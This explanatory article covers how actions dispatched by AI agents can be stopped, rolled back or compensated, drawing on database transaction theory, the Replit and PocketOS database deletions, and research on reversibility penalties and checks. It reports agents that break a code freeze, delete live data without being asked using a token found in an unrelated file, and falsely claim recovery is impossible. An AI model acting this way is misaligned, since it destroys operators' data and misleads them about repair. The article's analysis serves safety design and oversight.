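# Recalling actions already dispatched by AI agents and their subagents

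## What it takes to recall an agent's action

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, which are functions that run code, edit a database, send a message or move money. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines agents in much the same way. A mistaken action therefore has effects, meaning changes outside the model, such as a delivered email or a captured payment. Recalling an action means stopping it after the agent has dispatched it but before it takes effect, or undoing or repairing the effect afterwards. Database engineers worked on much of this problem decades before AI agents existed, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

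The model only produces text. In a tool call, that text names a function and its arguments. A surrounding program carries out the request and returns the result to the model as more text. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) represents one step of an agent as a triple of the model's context, the action that invokes a tool or skill, and the environment's feedback. Any effect happens between the action and the feedback, often on a machine that the agent's operator does not control. A tool may start a subagent, which is another agent that does part of the task with its own tool calls.

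### One run with a wrong list

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, an online shop overcharged 400 customers for delivery in March, and an operator gives an agent a customer list and tells it to correct the overcharges. The agent emails each customer to promise a refund, marks each row as refunded in the finance team's shared spreadsheet, starts a cloud job that reissues the invoices, and tells a subagent to issue the refunds. Twenty minutes later, the operator notices that the list is of February's customers, whom the shop had charged correctly.

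By then 250 emails have gone out and 150 are waiting in the shop's own mail queue. The agent has changed all 400 rows, and a colleague in finance has since edited eleven of them. The cloud job has replaced 200 invoice files. The subagent has sent 90 refund requests to the payment company, which confirmed 89. The other request timed out.

| Action | Still stoppable | Restorable from a record | Open only to compensation |
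|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 150 in the queue | None | 250 delivered |
| Shared spreadsheet | Nothing | 400 rows, with care over the colleague's eleven | Anything finance has already done on the strength of it |
| Cloud job | 200 remaining invoices | 200 replaced files, if the storage keeps old versions | The computing bill; invoices that customers have downloaded |
| Refunds | 310 requests not yet sent | None | 89 confirmed, perhaps 90 |

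The first column is separated from the other two by the commit point, the moment after which the acting system can no longer withdraw an effect on its own. *Jim Gray at IBM* (Lindsay, 2008) describes a database's commit point as a single write, which appends a commit record to the log on durable storage and makes the transaction permanent. An agent run has a separate commit point for every effect, including 250 for the delivered emails alone, and many of these are on other people's machines.

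The abort window is the time between dispatching an action and the last moment someone can cancel or reverse it. It can extend past the commit point. For example, a traveller cannot delete a booking from a hotel's system, but the hotel may accept a cancellation until six in the evening.

Rollback restores the state from before an action, so it needs a record of that state. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, explains the usual method. Each undoable operation also writes a log entry with the object, its old value and its new value, and the system undoes a transaction by undoing each action in its log. Gray compares the log to the string that Theseus unwound in the Labyrinth and followed back out. Following the string undid his journey but did not revive the Minotaur, because the Minotaur was not a "protected" object, Gray's term for something whose changes a system can undo. Gray also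 distinguishes "real" actions, such as operations on cash dispensers and airplane wings, which nobody can undo once they have happened.

Gray also saw the complication that the colleague's eleven rows raise. If one task changes a record, a second task changes it again, and the first then aborts, the second change should survive. Restoring yesterday's copy of the whole spreadsheet would erase the colleague's work along with the agent's.

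When the earlier state can't be restored, there is still compensation, a new action that makes up for a committed one without erasing it. If an employer underpays someone, Gray's remedy is another transaction that pays the difference. Lindsay's example is a fired missile, for which the compensation might be to "debit quantity on hand and send apologies". The shop can send 250 apologetic emails and ask 89 people to return money they did nothing to obtain, but some of them will refuse. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends attaching an explicit compensation to every action with side effects, but acknowledges that a sent email has no inverse.

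Such actions seem to be a small share of what agents do. Anthropic used its model Claude to classify close to a million tool calls on its public interface, in data from late 2025 and early 2026. It judged 0.8% of them, or roughly 8,000, to be irreversible, such as emailing a customer. The figure probably understates the problem for a business like the shop, because nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where edits are easy to revert. The classifier also looked at each call in isolation, so it could rate a spreadsheet edit as harmless even if someone in finance later acted on it.

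### The refund that timed out

The ninetieth refund is the hardest item in the table because nobody knows which column it belongs in. As *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out, an error from a remote service does not prove that nothing happened. The payment may have gone through even though the reply was lost. If the subagent tries again, the customer may get two refunds. If the operator assumes the refund went through and charges the customer to reverse it, the customer may pay back money that never arrived.

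An idempotency key, which is a label on the request, deals with the first of these dangers. The receiving service stores the label with the outcome. If a second request arrives with the same label, the service returns the earlier outcome and does not pay again. Gray's design already did something similar by giving deferred actions names, such as sequence numbers, so that the system could discard duplicates.

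The protection an idempotency key gives depends on the receiver. *Evidence-Guided Recovery* stresses that if the payment company has no record of the request, a copy saved on the agent's side cannot replace it. *Agent libOS* (2026) likewise finds that a local transaction or replay log is not enough by itself for external effects. A key makes a request safe to repeat but does not undo it. Safe repetition also matters during the repair, because a compensation can time out as easily as the action it is meant to offset.

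### Sagas, and why outsiders will not wait

A database transaction takes effect as a whole or not at all, and a long one holds database resources while shorter ones wait. To reduce these delays, *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposes writing the long task as a sequence of smaller transactions that other work can interleave with. The database system guarantees that either all the steps complete or compensating transactions run to amend the partial execution.

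The order matters. Suppose that steps T1 to Tj have committed when the saga aborts. The compensations then run backwards:

T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1

Booking a trip is one example, and Gray had already used a travel agent to show where ordinary transactions break down. T1 books the flight, T2 the hotel and T3 the car. No car is available, so T3 fails inside its own transaction and leaves no changes to undo. The system cancels the hotel (C2) and then the flight (C1), so the full history is T1, T2, C2, C1. The traveller may still lose money, because the airline keeps a fee. *ACTA* (Chrysanthis and Ramamritham, 1992), which formalises sagas, states that a compensation undoes a step semantically and need not return the database to its earlier state. Each step also becomes visible as soon as it commits, so other people may have acted on a booking before the system cancels it.

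The scheme has a gap in the shop's case because no step failed in a way that would trigger it. The emails arrived and the refunds went through; the fault is in the list, and the operator learned of it from outside the run. A textbook saga ends when its last step commits, so Chrysanthis and Ramamritham give that step no compensation. If the operator had noticed an hour later, with all 400 refunds paid, the saga would have counted as a success. A designer who wants to recall finished work has to write a compensation for the last step too, and keep all the compensations after the run ends.

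In a conventional saga, a programmer writes a compensation C for each step T in advance, but an agent picks its steps as it goes. SagaLLM, a system that applies sagas to planning by language models, uses prompts to find each tool's compensating operation and work out its inputs. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) objects that both are open to hallucination, which seems right, and a made-up account number in a repair payment would cause a second incident. Gray's older proposal looks safer. Each step, when it runs, returns the name and parameters of its compensating transaction, and the parent task logs them. A refund tool built this way would leave exact instructions for reversal before anyone needed them. Where no automatic compensation exists, Gray would accept a message to a human with the text "Help, I can't handle this".

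Compensation would be unnecessary if every party waited to commit until all the others were ready, and two-phase commit is the standard protocol for arranging that. A coordinator asks each participant to prepare. A participant that answers yes has done everything short of committing, has logged what it needs to finish or reverse the work, and can no longer back out alone. The coordinator tells them all to commit if everyone answers yes, and they all abort if anyone answers no. Gray compares this to a wedding, where the minister collects both promises before pronouncing the couple married. A participant that has said yes must keep its resources tied up until it hears the outcome, and it may wait a long time if the coordinator crashes. A bank that took part would have to freeze accounts while it waited for a shop's agent, which may run for hours or fail partway through, and the bank would get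 nothing in return. Email has no prepare step. The receiving server accepts a message or refuses it, and the person who reads it has not joined any protocol.

The remaining option is for the sender to delay the action. Gray's rule for real actions was to log them and carry them out only at commit, and *Cordon* (2026) formalizes this as a commit rule for agents.

### Stopping the agent, withdrawing its authority, undoing its work

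The operator will probably press stop first. This ends the loop in which the model produces new tool calls, but it may not end anything else. The mail queue can keep sending messages, the cloud provider can keep running the job, and a subagent that runs as a separate process can keep issuing refunds. Even in the nested transactions that Chrysanthis and Ramamritham describe, aborting a parent aborts only the children that have not yet committed.

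To withdraw authority, the operator revokes the credentials, and the payment company then refuses any new request that relies on them, including the subagent's. Requests it accepted just before that may still go through, so revocation does not immediately bring quiescence, the state in which withdrawn authority can cause no further effects.

Neither measure returns any money. Undoing an action takes new actions, which need permission. *Evidence-Guided Recovery* describes compensation as a separate operation with its own permissions, dependencies and failures, and *Agent libOS* would require separate authorisation for it. An operator who revokes every credential connected with refunds also locks out the process that would reverse them, so that process needs its own narrow credential.

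*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep state from one session to the next, treats authority and undoing as separate requirements. The first, authority monotonicity, allows a stored record to influence an action only while a current, unrevoked permission covers it. The second, rollback traceability, requires every action to link back to the records that justified it. In the shop, that link would let the operator find all the emails, rows, files and refunds that came from the February list and need repair. Without such links, even perfect revocation would only stop the damage from growing, and nobody could tell how large it was.

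### How rarely researchers have built the last part

Ding and colleagues also divide rollback by what it reverses. Internal-state rollback reverts something the agent has stored. The shop's agent may have saved a note that these 400 people are owed money, and if the note survives, next week's run could email them again. Workflow rollback compensates for a partly completed task, as a saga does. External-effect rollback undoes a committed side effect, such as a payment or a deletion.

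Of the 435 works they coded, 27 (about 6%) offer rollback of any of these kinds. The share rose from zero before 2025 to 9.5% in 2026, so the subject is more new than neglected. They judge rollback of external effects to be the rarest kind but give no separate count for it, so the ranking is their reading of the literature, not a measurement. The corpus also covers only research within a set scope, so it doesn't show how many products offer rollback. Still, they found no work in it that reported how often recovery from corrupted state succeeded or what it cost.

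Restoring the agent can add to the external damage. Ding and colleagues highlight a 2026 result on checkpoints, which are saved copies of an agent's state. When an operator restores a checkpoint and lets the agent continue, the model generates its requests again, and external systems receive them as new unless the system has recorded the earlier effects and replays their results. If the shop's operator rewinds the agent to the start and swaps in the March list, any customer who is on both lists and was among the 89 could receive a second refund, because a newly generated request may well carry a new idempotency key.

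## Two deleted databases: Replit in 2025 and PocketOS in 2026

Coding agents deleted the live databases of two companies, SaaStr in July 2025 and PocketOS in April 2026. SaaStr's founder recovered his data within about a day, through a restore feature that the agent had told him would not work. PocketOS recovered its data after about two days, when its hosting provider restored a copy that its founder had not known existed.

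### Replit, July 2025

Replit is a service for building and hosting apps by describing them to an agent in plain language. Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent more than 100 hours over nine days building an app with it. According to SaaStr's own account, the database held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin later said that the deleted data was real but the app was a demo, according to heise's *Artificial intelligence*.

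The agent could write to the live database because Replit used a single database for preview, testing and live use, which SaaStr's team had not realised. Lemkin had also declared a code freeze, an order to change nothing without explicit permission, and SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. But the freeze existed only as text for the model to read, and Replit's system did not block writes during it. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) reports Lemkin's public complaint that nobody could enforce a freeze on such a service, and says the agent broke the freeze again seconds later.

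According to Lemkin's posts, the deletion happened at the end of 17 July. The agent said it ran `npm run db:push`, which changes a database's tables to match definitions in the app's code. 80 Level quotes the agent as writing that it "panicked" because the database appeared empty, and that it thought the command was safe because the underlying tool had reported no changes. This explanation doesn't make sense, because if the database was already empty, something else had emptied it first. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed that the agent had deleted production data (Fortune, 2025), but the exact command and the time it took ("seconds") come from text the agent generated afterwards. In that text, the agent also wrote that it had destroyed months of work, although the project was nine days old.

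The agent was also wrong about recovery. It wrote that Replit's rollback did not cover databases and that it had destroyed every earlier version. Replit had launched a feature two months earlier that could roll back databases, and its quick-start documentation already described the rollback of database changes, as The Stack pointed out. According to *Replit App History* (Soto, 2025), each checkpoint of an app includes the state of its database, which ran on the servers of another company, Neon. Neon tracks every change and typically keeps the history for up to seven days. To roll back, Replit requests a branch from Neon, a version of the database as it stood at the checkpoint, and makes that branch the live database.

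Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces his posts reporting the deletion and the recovery, both dated 18 July.

The commit point was the moment the database carried out the agent's command. The deletion was still recallable because the agent could write to the database but evidently not to Neon's history of it. That left an abort window of up to seven days, of which Lemkin used about one. If he had believed the agent and started rebuilding, the window would have closed without anyone trying the restore button. He needed a way to learn about this backup from something other than the agent.

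Masad announced that Replit was introducing separate databases for development and live use, and a planning-only mode in which the agent can discuss changes but not make them. In IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, a Replit spokesperson said that the agent had "hallucinated" the claim about recovery, and that it now searches Replit's documentation before it answers. Separating the databases is the most useful change, because it would have kept the agent away from the live data.

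It also changed how recovery works. According to Replit's current documentation, rolling back to a checkpoint restores only the development database, not the live one, so the rollback that recovered Lemkin's data would no longer be enough. A separate tool can restore the live database to any second within a window that defaults to seven days. Owners can cut that window to six hours or switch it off. After a restore, an owner can go back to an even earlier moment but not forward again, so choosing the wrong timestamp can destroy good data.

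### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use for reservations, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, Cursor, a coding tool running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. The main source for what happened in that session is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane.

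The agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, the storage that holds a database, at the hosting provider Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. The deletion required a token, a string that shows Railway a request comes from an authorised customer. In a file unrelated to its task, the agent found a token that Crane's company had created for adding and removing web domains. It then sent Railway a single request, `volumeDelete`, with the volume's identifier. By Crane's count, the production database was gone nine seconds later. When Crane asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging.

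The agent sent its request to Railway with a Railway token. Crane published the request, and Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab published the same one in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent did not have to look for backups, because Railway's own system deleted or hid them along with the volume. These accounts, from the two parties with direct knowledge, contradict *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026), which draws on an interview with the head of a security company. In Smith's version, the agent finds a key to Amazon's cloud and looks for the backups after deleting the database.

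Crane and Abdelwahab agree that the token could do anything in the account, but they disagree about why. Crane writes that Railway offered no narrower tokens. Abdelwahab lists tokens for an account, a workspace and a single project, and concedes that the page for creating them did not make the choice obvious. Those levels limit where a token works but don't seem to limit what it can do there, so Crane may well be right that he could not have created one that worked only for domains.

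PocketOS had less protection than it thought because its regular backups sat in the same volume as the database. The newest copy Crane could still reach was three months old, and he restored that one. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day rebuilding reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. The payment company also went on billing some newer customers whose PocketOS accounts were missing from the restored copy.

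Crane alerted Railway on X within ten minutes of the deletion, but more than 30 hours later Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday, and that he and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said the restore took 30 minutes. The 30 minutes began when the two men got in touch, so most of the two days passed before Crane reached someone who could act.

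Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data again. Railway keeps offsite "disaster backups" for every customer, even those who have not set up backups. Abdelwahab adds that the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable in the dashboard, but does not say which copy Railway restored from. At least one backup that Crane could not see therefore survived, although the deletion affected every recent backup visible to him.

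### The change that would have made it recallable

For PocketOS, the commit point came when Railway accepted the API request to delete the volume. If someone had deleted the same volume from Railway's dashboard, Railway would have kept the data for 48 hours and offered an undo, but API requests skipped that delay. This makes it harder to rate a delete command's danger in advance, because whether the deletion can be undone depends on how it is requested.

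Delayed deletion would have helped more than any other change. With this approach, the provider takes the volume out of service at once but destroys the data only after a waiting period. Crane noticed the loss within minutes, so a 48-hour delay would have let him recover everything, including that afternoon's reservations, without help from Railway's staff. Railway has since added the delay to its API and now delays deleting backups too.

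The delay doesn't help if an agent deletes a volume on a Friday afternoon and nobody notices until Monday, because the data is gone by then. It also protects only against deletion of the volume itself. A Railway customer posting as docrocket-mad, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, asked for the same rescue as PocketOS after a command inside the database had removed its tables. The volume still exists in such a case, with the damage saved on it, so Railway has no pending deletion to cancel. A delay is also a drawback when a deletion should be final soon, such as when a person asks a company to erase their personal data.

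Separately held backups cover more kinds of accident, and they suit Replit's case better because the agent there damaged a database's contents rather than deleting a whole resource. They work only if the credential that can delete the data cannot delete the copies. According to Railway's documentation, wiping a volume still deletes all of its backups, and customers who want protection against that should export their own copies. A daily export to another provider would have spared Crane the three-month gap, though he would still have lost the bookings made since the last export.

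Crane's first demand was a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete, for example by text message or email. Commenters on Hacker News argued that an "are you sure?" reply from Railway's interface would not have stopped the agent, which would have sent a second request to say yes. One had built a safer variant, in which the first request only lists what the deletion would remove and returns a code, and the second must include that code. This lets a person check the list before the deletion, but an agent that receives the code can still use it. A message to a phone the agent cannot access is harder to get around.

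Even then, a confirmation can only prevent a deletion, not recall one that somebody has approved. The agent treated the volume as a staging volume, and a busy founder could have approved a request that described it that way. To guard against that, the confirmation request would have to come from Railway and name the live service that used the volume.

### Faster than anyone can watch

Neither company could have relied on a person watching the screen. In the PocketOS case, someone would have had to catch a single request, because there was no half-finished deletion to interrupt. Deletions that proceed file by file can be interrupted partway, but they can also be very fast. In September 2026, TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reported a developer's claim that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds. At that rate, about 468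 files a second, someone who needed ten seconds to notice, understand and press stop would have lost about 4,700 files. The figures come from a single Reddit post that its author has since deleted, so they illustrate the possible speed but don't establish it.

A mistake in the command itself can be enough to cause data loss. In December 2025, Claude Code issued a command to delete three project folders but added `~/` to the end of the list, which on a Mac means the user's entire home directory (Willison, 2025).

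Backups can fail as well. In October 2026 the makers of the Swedish edition of *The Challenge*, a television competition, lost the finished edit of a season weeks before its release. Their backup system had also failed, so they had to re-edit the season from the surviving raw footage. The cause is disputed. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* cites sources of the newspaper Aftonbladet who blame an AI agent with access to the production server, while the broadcaster TV4 investigated and blamed "the human factor", not AI.

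### The agent or the permissions

Cooper blamed the PocketOS deletion on a "rogue customer AI" holding a token with full permissions. There is a good case for blaming the agents. Both had written instructions that forbade what they did, and Crane points out that he was paying for a leading model and had put explicit safety rules in his project. The PocketOS agent searched unrelated files for a credential that nobody had given it for the task, and the Replit agent made false statements about recovery when Lemkin needed accurate information. Bad permissions don't explain any of this behavior. But the agents' written confessions, which both founders published, are weak evidence of why they acted. A model asked to explain a mistake produces a plausible explanation that may be false, and the Replit agent's was wrong on points that Lemkin could check.

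Many Hacker News commenters blamed Crane instead, for leaving a powerful token where an agent could read it and for keeping no backup elsewhere. Others put part of the blame on Railway. These criticisms explain why work on a test system could reach live data and why a single request could do so much damage.

The best evidence for it is a deletion reported eleven days before the one at PocketOS. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) describes how a Railway customer with two conflicting volumes used the same `volumeDelete` request to remove one of them, but deleted the wrong one, which held the production data. The post mentions no agent. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. So at least one person at Railway could describe the gap before Crane's agent ran into it. The reply did not mention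 the offsite backups that Abdelwahab later said covered every customer. PocketOS may have got its data back partly because millions of people had seen Crane's complaint.

A more obedient model would make such requests rarer, but it would not have helped antjanlaban, and it cannot help once a request has been sent. Abdelwahab argues that agents also respond poorly to their own mistakes, tending to press on and sometimes making them worse, but offers no measurements. The delay Railway added works regardless of who sends the request, and a provider can build it without first deciding who was to blame.

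## Rating tools by whether their effects can be undone, and planning accordingly

When PocketOS lost its database, a Railway customer's ability to undo a deletion depended on whether the request came through the dashboard or the API. A program that decides which tool calls an agent may make can account for such differences only if someone has recorded them. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose a common format for recording them, called Reversibility Classes, which gives each tool one of five ratings.

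| Class | What recovery takes | Example | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside has changed | Reading from a database | Act |
| R1, restorable | Putting the exact earlier state back | Committing a change in Git, a program that records versions of files | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a limited cost, that leads to an acceptable equivalent | Creating a database table | Ask, or spend from a pre-approved budget |
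| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Closing a browser tab | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing will do it, as with a disclosure or the loss of the only copy | Running a query that can change any data | Never act without explicit authorisation |

An R1 rating has three conditions. A full record of the earlier state must exist. The principal (whoever is acting) must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help. No outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. The PocketOS deletion failed the second condition because a copy existed but only Railway's staff could restore it.

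A tool takes the rating of its worst effect, and an unrated tool normally counts as R4. Rules can lower the rating for narrow uses, such as running a file tool in preview mode. An operator can also lower a tool to R1 by saving the earlier state before each call. This doesn't apply to calls that disclose information, because restoring a backup can't undo the disclosure. By default, the software stops the agent and refers anything rated R2 or higher to a person.

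### How far to trust a rating

Waghmare and Sufi drafted ratings, with AI assistance, for 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect agents to tools. They rated 333 tools R0, 31 R1, 18 R2, 39 R3 and 115 R4. By these ratings, more than half of the 203 tools that change anything have irreversible effects.

Many servers already label their own tools. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), the labels include four hints: whether a tool only reads, whether it can destroy something, whether repeating a call has further effect, and whether it reaches outside systems. A tool without hints is assumed to be destructive and to reach outside systems, which is a sensible default. But no hint covers whether an action can be undone, who may undo it, or what that would take.

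Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into their own classes for the 481 tools where they could verify them. The resulting rating differed from the registry's for 118 tools, about a quarter. It was stricter for 85 and laxer for 33. The laxer ratings are more worrying because they include ten tools that the servers mark as read-only but the registry rates as irreversible.

The registry's ratings are not fully reliable either. Sufi rated 148 tools from a sample of 150, and only 75 of those ratings matched the registry's. Another 67 were higher and six were lower. This was a weak test, since Sufi is a co-author and, for 139 of the tools, approved ratings that an AI had proposed. The match rate of about half also overstates the disagreement, because the sample included every R1 and R2 tool but only a tenth of the R0 tools. Weighted by the registry's actual mix, the match rate is about 74%.

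Agreement varied widely by class, and that variation matters more than the average. Sufi confirmed 28 of 34 R0 ratings and 30 of 34 R4 ratings, but only one of 31 R1 ratings. Errors in R1 do the most damage because it is the class in which an agent may change things without asking. Many of the differences came from assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. Those facts vary between companies, so even careful raters could not settle them for everyone. An operator can start from the R0 and R4 ratings, but should treat an R1 rating as a guess until someone has tried the undo in the operator's own setup.

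### Undo commands that erase a colleague's work

Waghmare and Sufi tried some of these undos themselves. In one experiment, they saved a copy of a text file, let an agent edit the file, and then had a second writer change a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy returned the file exactly to its state before the agent's edit, so a check comparing the two would have passed. But the restore also erased the second writer's work in all four versions of the file they tested.

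They also tested two safer methods. The first restores the saved copy only if nobody has edited the file since the agent did, so here it left both edits in place for a person to sort out. The second, a three-way merge, compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, and removes only the agent's changes. This worked when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When they were on the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged.

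The documented way to undo a Git commit is to move the branch back by one commit. When a colleague had already added a commit on top of the agent's, this removed the colleague's commit from the branch and kept the agent's, although the colleague's file survived on disk. If the agent had committed partway through merging two branches, the undo also lost Git's record of the unfinished merge. The registry's R1 rating for this tool is therefore correct only under certain conditions.

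The same thing happened in SQLite, a small database program, where deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone else had since added. For changes to existing rows, the tool committed each change before it returned, so the database's own rollback command could not undo it. Waghmare and Sufi instead saved the old value and restored it only where the row still held the value the agent had written. In the online shop's spreadsheet, this method would restore 389 rows automatically and leave the colleague's eleven for a person to review.

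These were small tests on made-up files, with the writers taking turns, so they don't show what happens when two people save at the same moment. But they do show that a tool's name isn't enough to judge whether its effects can be undone. After a browser tab was closed, Chromium and Firefox could restore unsaved text from a plain text box, but the tested version of Safari could not. None of the three restored unsaved text from a rich-text editor.

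### Charging an agent for the options it removes

The classes also ignore scale, since sending one email and sending 400 are both R4. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) addresses this problem in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. One way to discourage irreversible actions is to penalise the agent when it can no longer return to a reference state. But an agent that breaks one of a hundred vases already receives the maximum penalty, so it has no reason to spare the other ninety-nine.

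Relative reachability looks at every state the agent could have got to, not just one. Let R(x; y) measure how easily the agent can get from state x to state y, from 0 for never to 1 for certainly. If s is the agent's current state, b is a baseline state and N is the number of possible states, the penalty is

d(s; b) = (1/N) × the sum, over all states y, of max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0)

This penalty is the average loss of reachability, ignoring any gains. Suppose there are 100 states, all reachable from the baseline. An action that puts one of them permanently out of reach gets a penalty of 0.01, and an action that puts 40 permanently out of reach gets 0.40. The agent maximises its task reward minus β times the penalty, where β sets how much the penalty counts. With a suitable β, an agent with the task of making an omelette still breaks eggs, but an agent crossing a room walks around a vase,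 because the detour reduces its task reward very little.

If the baseline for measuring changes is the starting state, the agent is also penalized for irreversible changes that other people make, and it learns to prevent them. In one test, it took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt to stop a diner from eating it. An office agent with this flaw might block a colleague's legitimate changes. Krakovna and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing the current state with the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped its last action. They also projected both states forward to catch delayed effects.

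In a puzzle where the agent had to push a box out of its way, relative reachability led it to take a longer route and leave the box where it could still be moved. The simpler penalty led it to push the box into a corner, where it was stuck permanently. The exact calculation needs the reachability between every pair of states, which is feasible in these tiny grids but not for a company's mailboxes and bank accounts, because nobody could list all their possible states. The company can still apply the principle that the penalty for an action should grow with how much it makes unreachable.

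### Learning the way back

Another approach trains the agent to undo its own work. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) uses two policies, or rules for choosing actions. One attempts the task, and the other, the reset policy, learns to return everything to the start. Before each action, the reset policy estimates how well it could recover afterwards, which in the simplest version is the probability of a successful reset. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the system blocks the action and the reset policy takes over. In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut resets that needed outside help by 78% without increasing the steps needed to solve the task.

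Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that, with this method, an agent cannot learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has been in that state or a similar one. That is tolerable for a simulated robot but not for an agent with access to a live database. The method also treats all failures as equally bad, whether the robot breaks a wine glass or pushes a block out of reach.

*REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) measures what happens to agents as mistakes become harder to reverse. Its simulated tasks have a setting, ρ, that runs from 0 (fully reversible) to 1. To check whether an agent is permanently stuck, a "reset oracle" saves the simulation's state, searches for a way back to the start, and then restores the saved state.

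In a task where a robot arm pushes an object around a table, agents that trained without outside resets got permanently stuck in 10% of runs at the low end of the scale and 95% at the high end. Agents that were reset after every attempt never got stuck. To check whether agents got stuck simply because the task was harder, Shaik and Venkataraman added a shelf within the arm's reach that caught falling objects. Objects left the table just as often, but no agent got stuck. In a separate navigation task at ρ = 1, the learned reset policies from *Leave no Trace* got stuck in nearly every run because there was no way back for them to learn.

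Small risks add up over a long run. If every step has a probability ε of an unrecoverable mistake, the probability of making none in t steps is (1 − ε)^t. With ε at 0.1%, this probability is 37% after 1,000 steps and less than 1% after 5,000. The same calculation applies to a deployed language model, even though, unlike these robots, it usually doesn't learn on the job.

Shaik and Venkataraman also built a shield that overrides the agent when recovery starts to look unlikely. In the navigation task, it cut the rate of getting stuck from 63% to zero at ρ = 0.25 but made almost no difference at 0.75. In the robot-arm task at high ρ, it predicted falls very accurately but prevented none, because the object was already sliding and the arm could not reach around to stop it. Even a shield with the oracle's perfect knowledge failed there. For recall, this means a warning has to arrive while the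 agent can still choose not to act.

### A reversibility score with a cut-off

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) applies a check of this kind to language-model agents before each tool call that would change something. A person first records which tools can reverse or compensate for which others. An exact reversal scores w, the person's confidence in the entry, which is at most 1. If a reversal has a condition attached, it scores zero when the condition does not hold. A compensation scores w × (1 − loss), where loss represents things like a cancellation fee. Irreversible actions and external side effects score zero.

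If undoing an action takes several steps, the sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks the action if that score is below 0.80. For example, with a confidence of 0.9, a compensation that loses 10% scores 0.81 and passes, while one that loses 15% scores 0.765 and fails.

Kang and colleagues tested six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. POLAR improved the average task score in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. Four of the six airline agents gained between 0.11 and 0.18 points on a scale from 0 to 1, but most of the retail agents got worse, and one fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR blocked that agent's calls to return a delivered order more often than any other call, although such a return is an ordinary customer request.

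The airline gains are also hard to attribute to the scoring. In a separate test with one of the models, Kang and colleagues kept only the entries for exact, unconditional reversal. The airline had none, so POLAR refused almost every change. The average score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. This test therefore gives no evidence that working out an undo path helps more than refusing almost every change. Task scores don't directly measure prevented harm, so POLAR may have benefits that the test missed. But the retail results show the drawback of a fixed cut-off, which ignores how much the customer wants the action and how likely it is to be a mistake.

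### When a pause is worth its cost

A better rule weighs the risk against the cost of checking. An agent should pause for a person when

p × D > c

where p is the probability that the action is a mistake, D is the extra loss from being unable to undo it, and c is the cost of the pause.

Suppose the shop's customer list is wrong 3% of the time, checking it takes €10 of the operator's time, and the refunds average €6. If customers return a third of the money they receive by mistake, a wrong batch of 400 refunds costs the shop €1,600. Then p × D is €48, more than the €10 check, so the agent should pause. The operator can restore the spreadsheet except for about €20 of work on rows that a colleague has edited, so p × D is only €0.60, less than the check, and the agent should carry on.

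The rule goes wrong if a program applies it to one tool call at a time. A single mistaken refund costs the shop €4, which makes p × D 12 cents, so the agent would send all 400 without asking. But the refunds all come from one list, so they are right or wrong together. The program has to add up the losses from every action that depends on the same assumption.

The order of the steps can change whether the agent should pause. Suppose it updates the spreadsheet before sending refunds, and nine times out of ten this exposes a wrong list because finance has no overcharge recorded for those customers. The chance of sending refunds from a wrong list drops from 3% to 0.3%, and p × D drops to €4.80, which makes going ahead cheaper than pausing.

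| Plan | Chance of refunds from a wrong list | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds first, no pause | 3% | €48.60 |
| Operator checks the list before anything happens | None, if the check never fails | €10.00 |
| Spreadsheet first, refunds last, no pause | 0.3% | €5.40 |

The first and last rows include the €0.60 for repairing the spreadsheet. The figures are invented, and the result depends on how much the early steps reveal. If the spreadsheet revealed only half of the wrong lists, p × D would be €24 and the pause would still be worth it.

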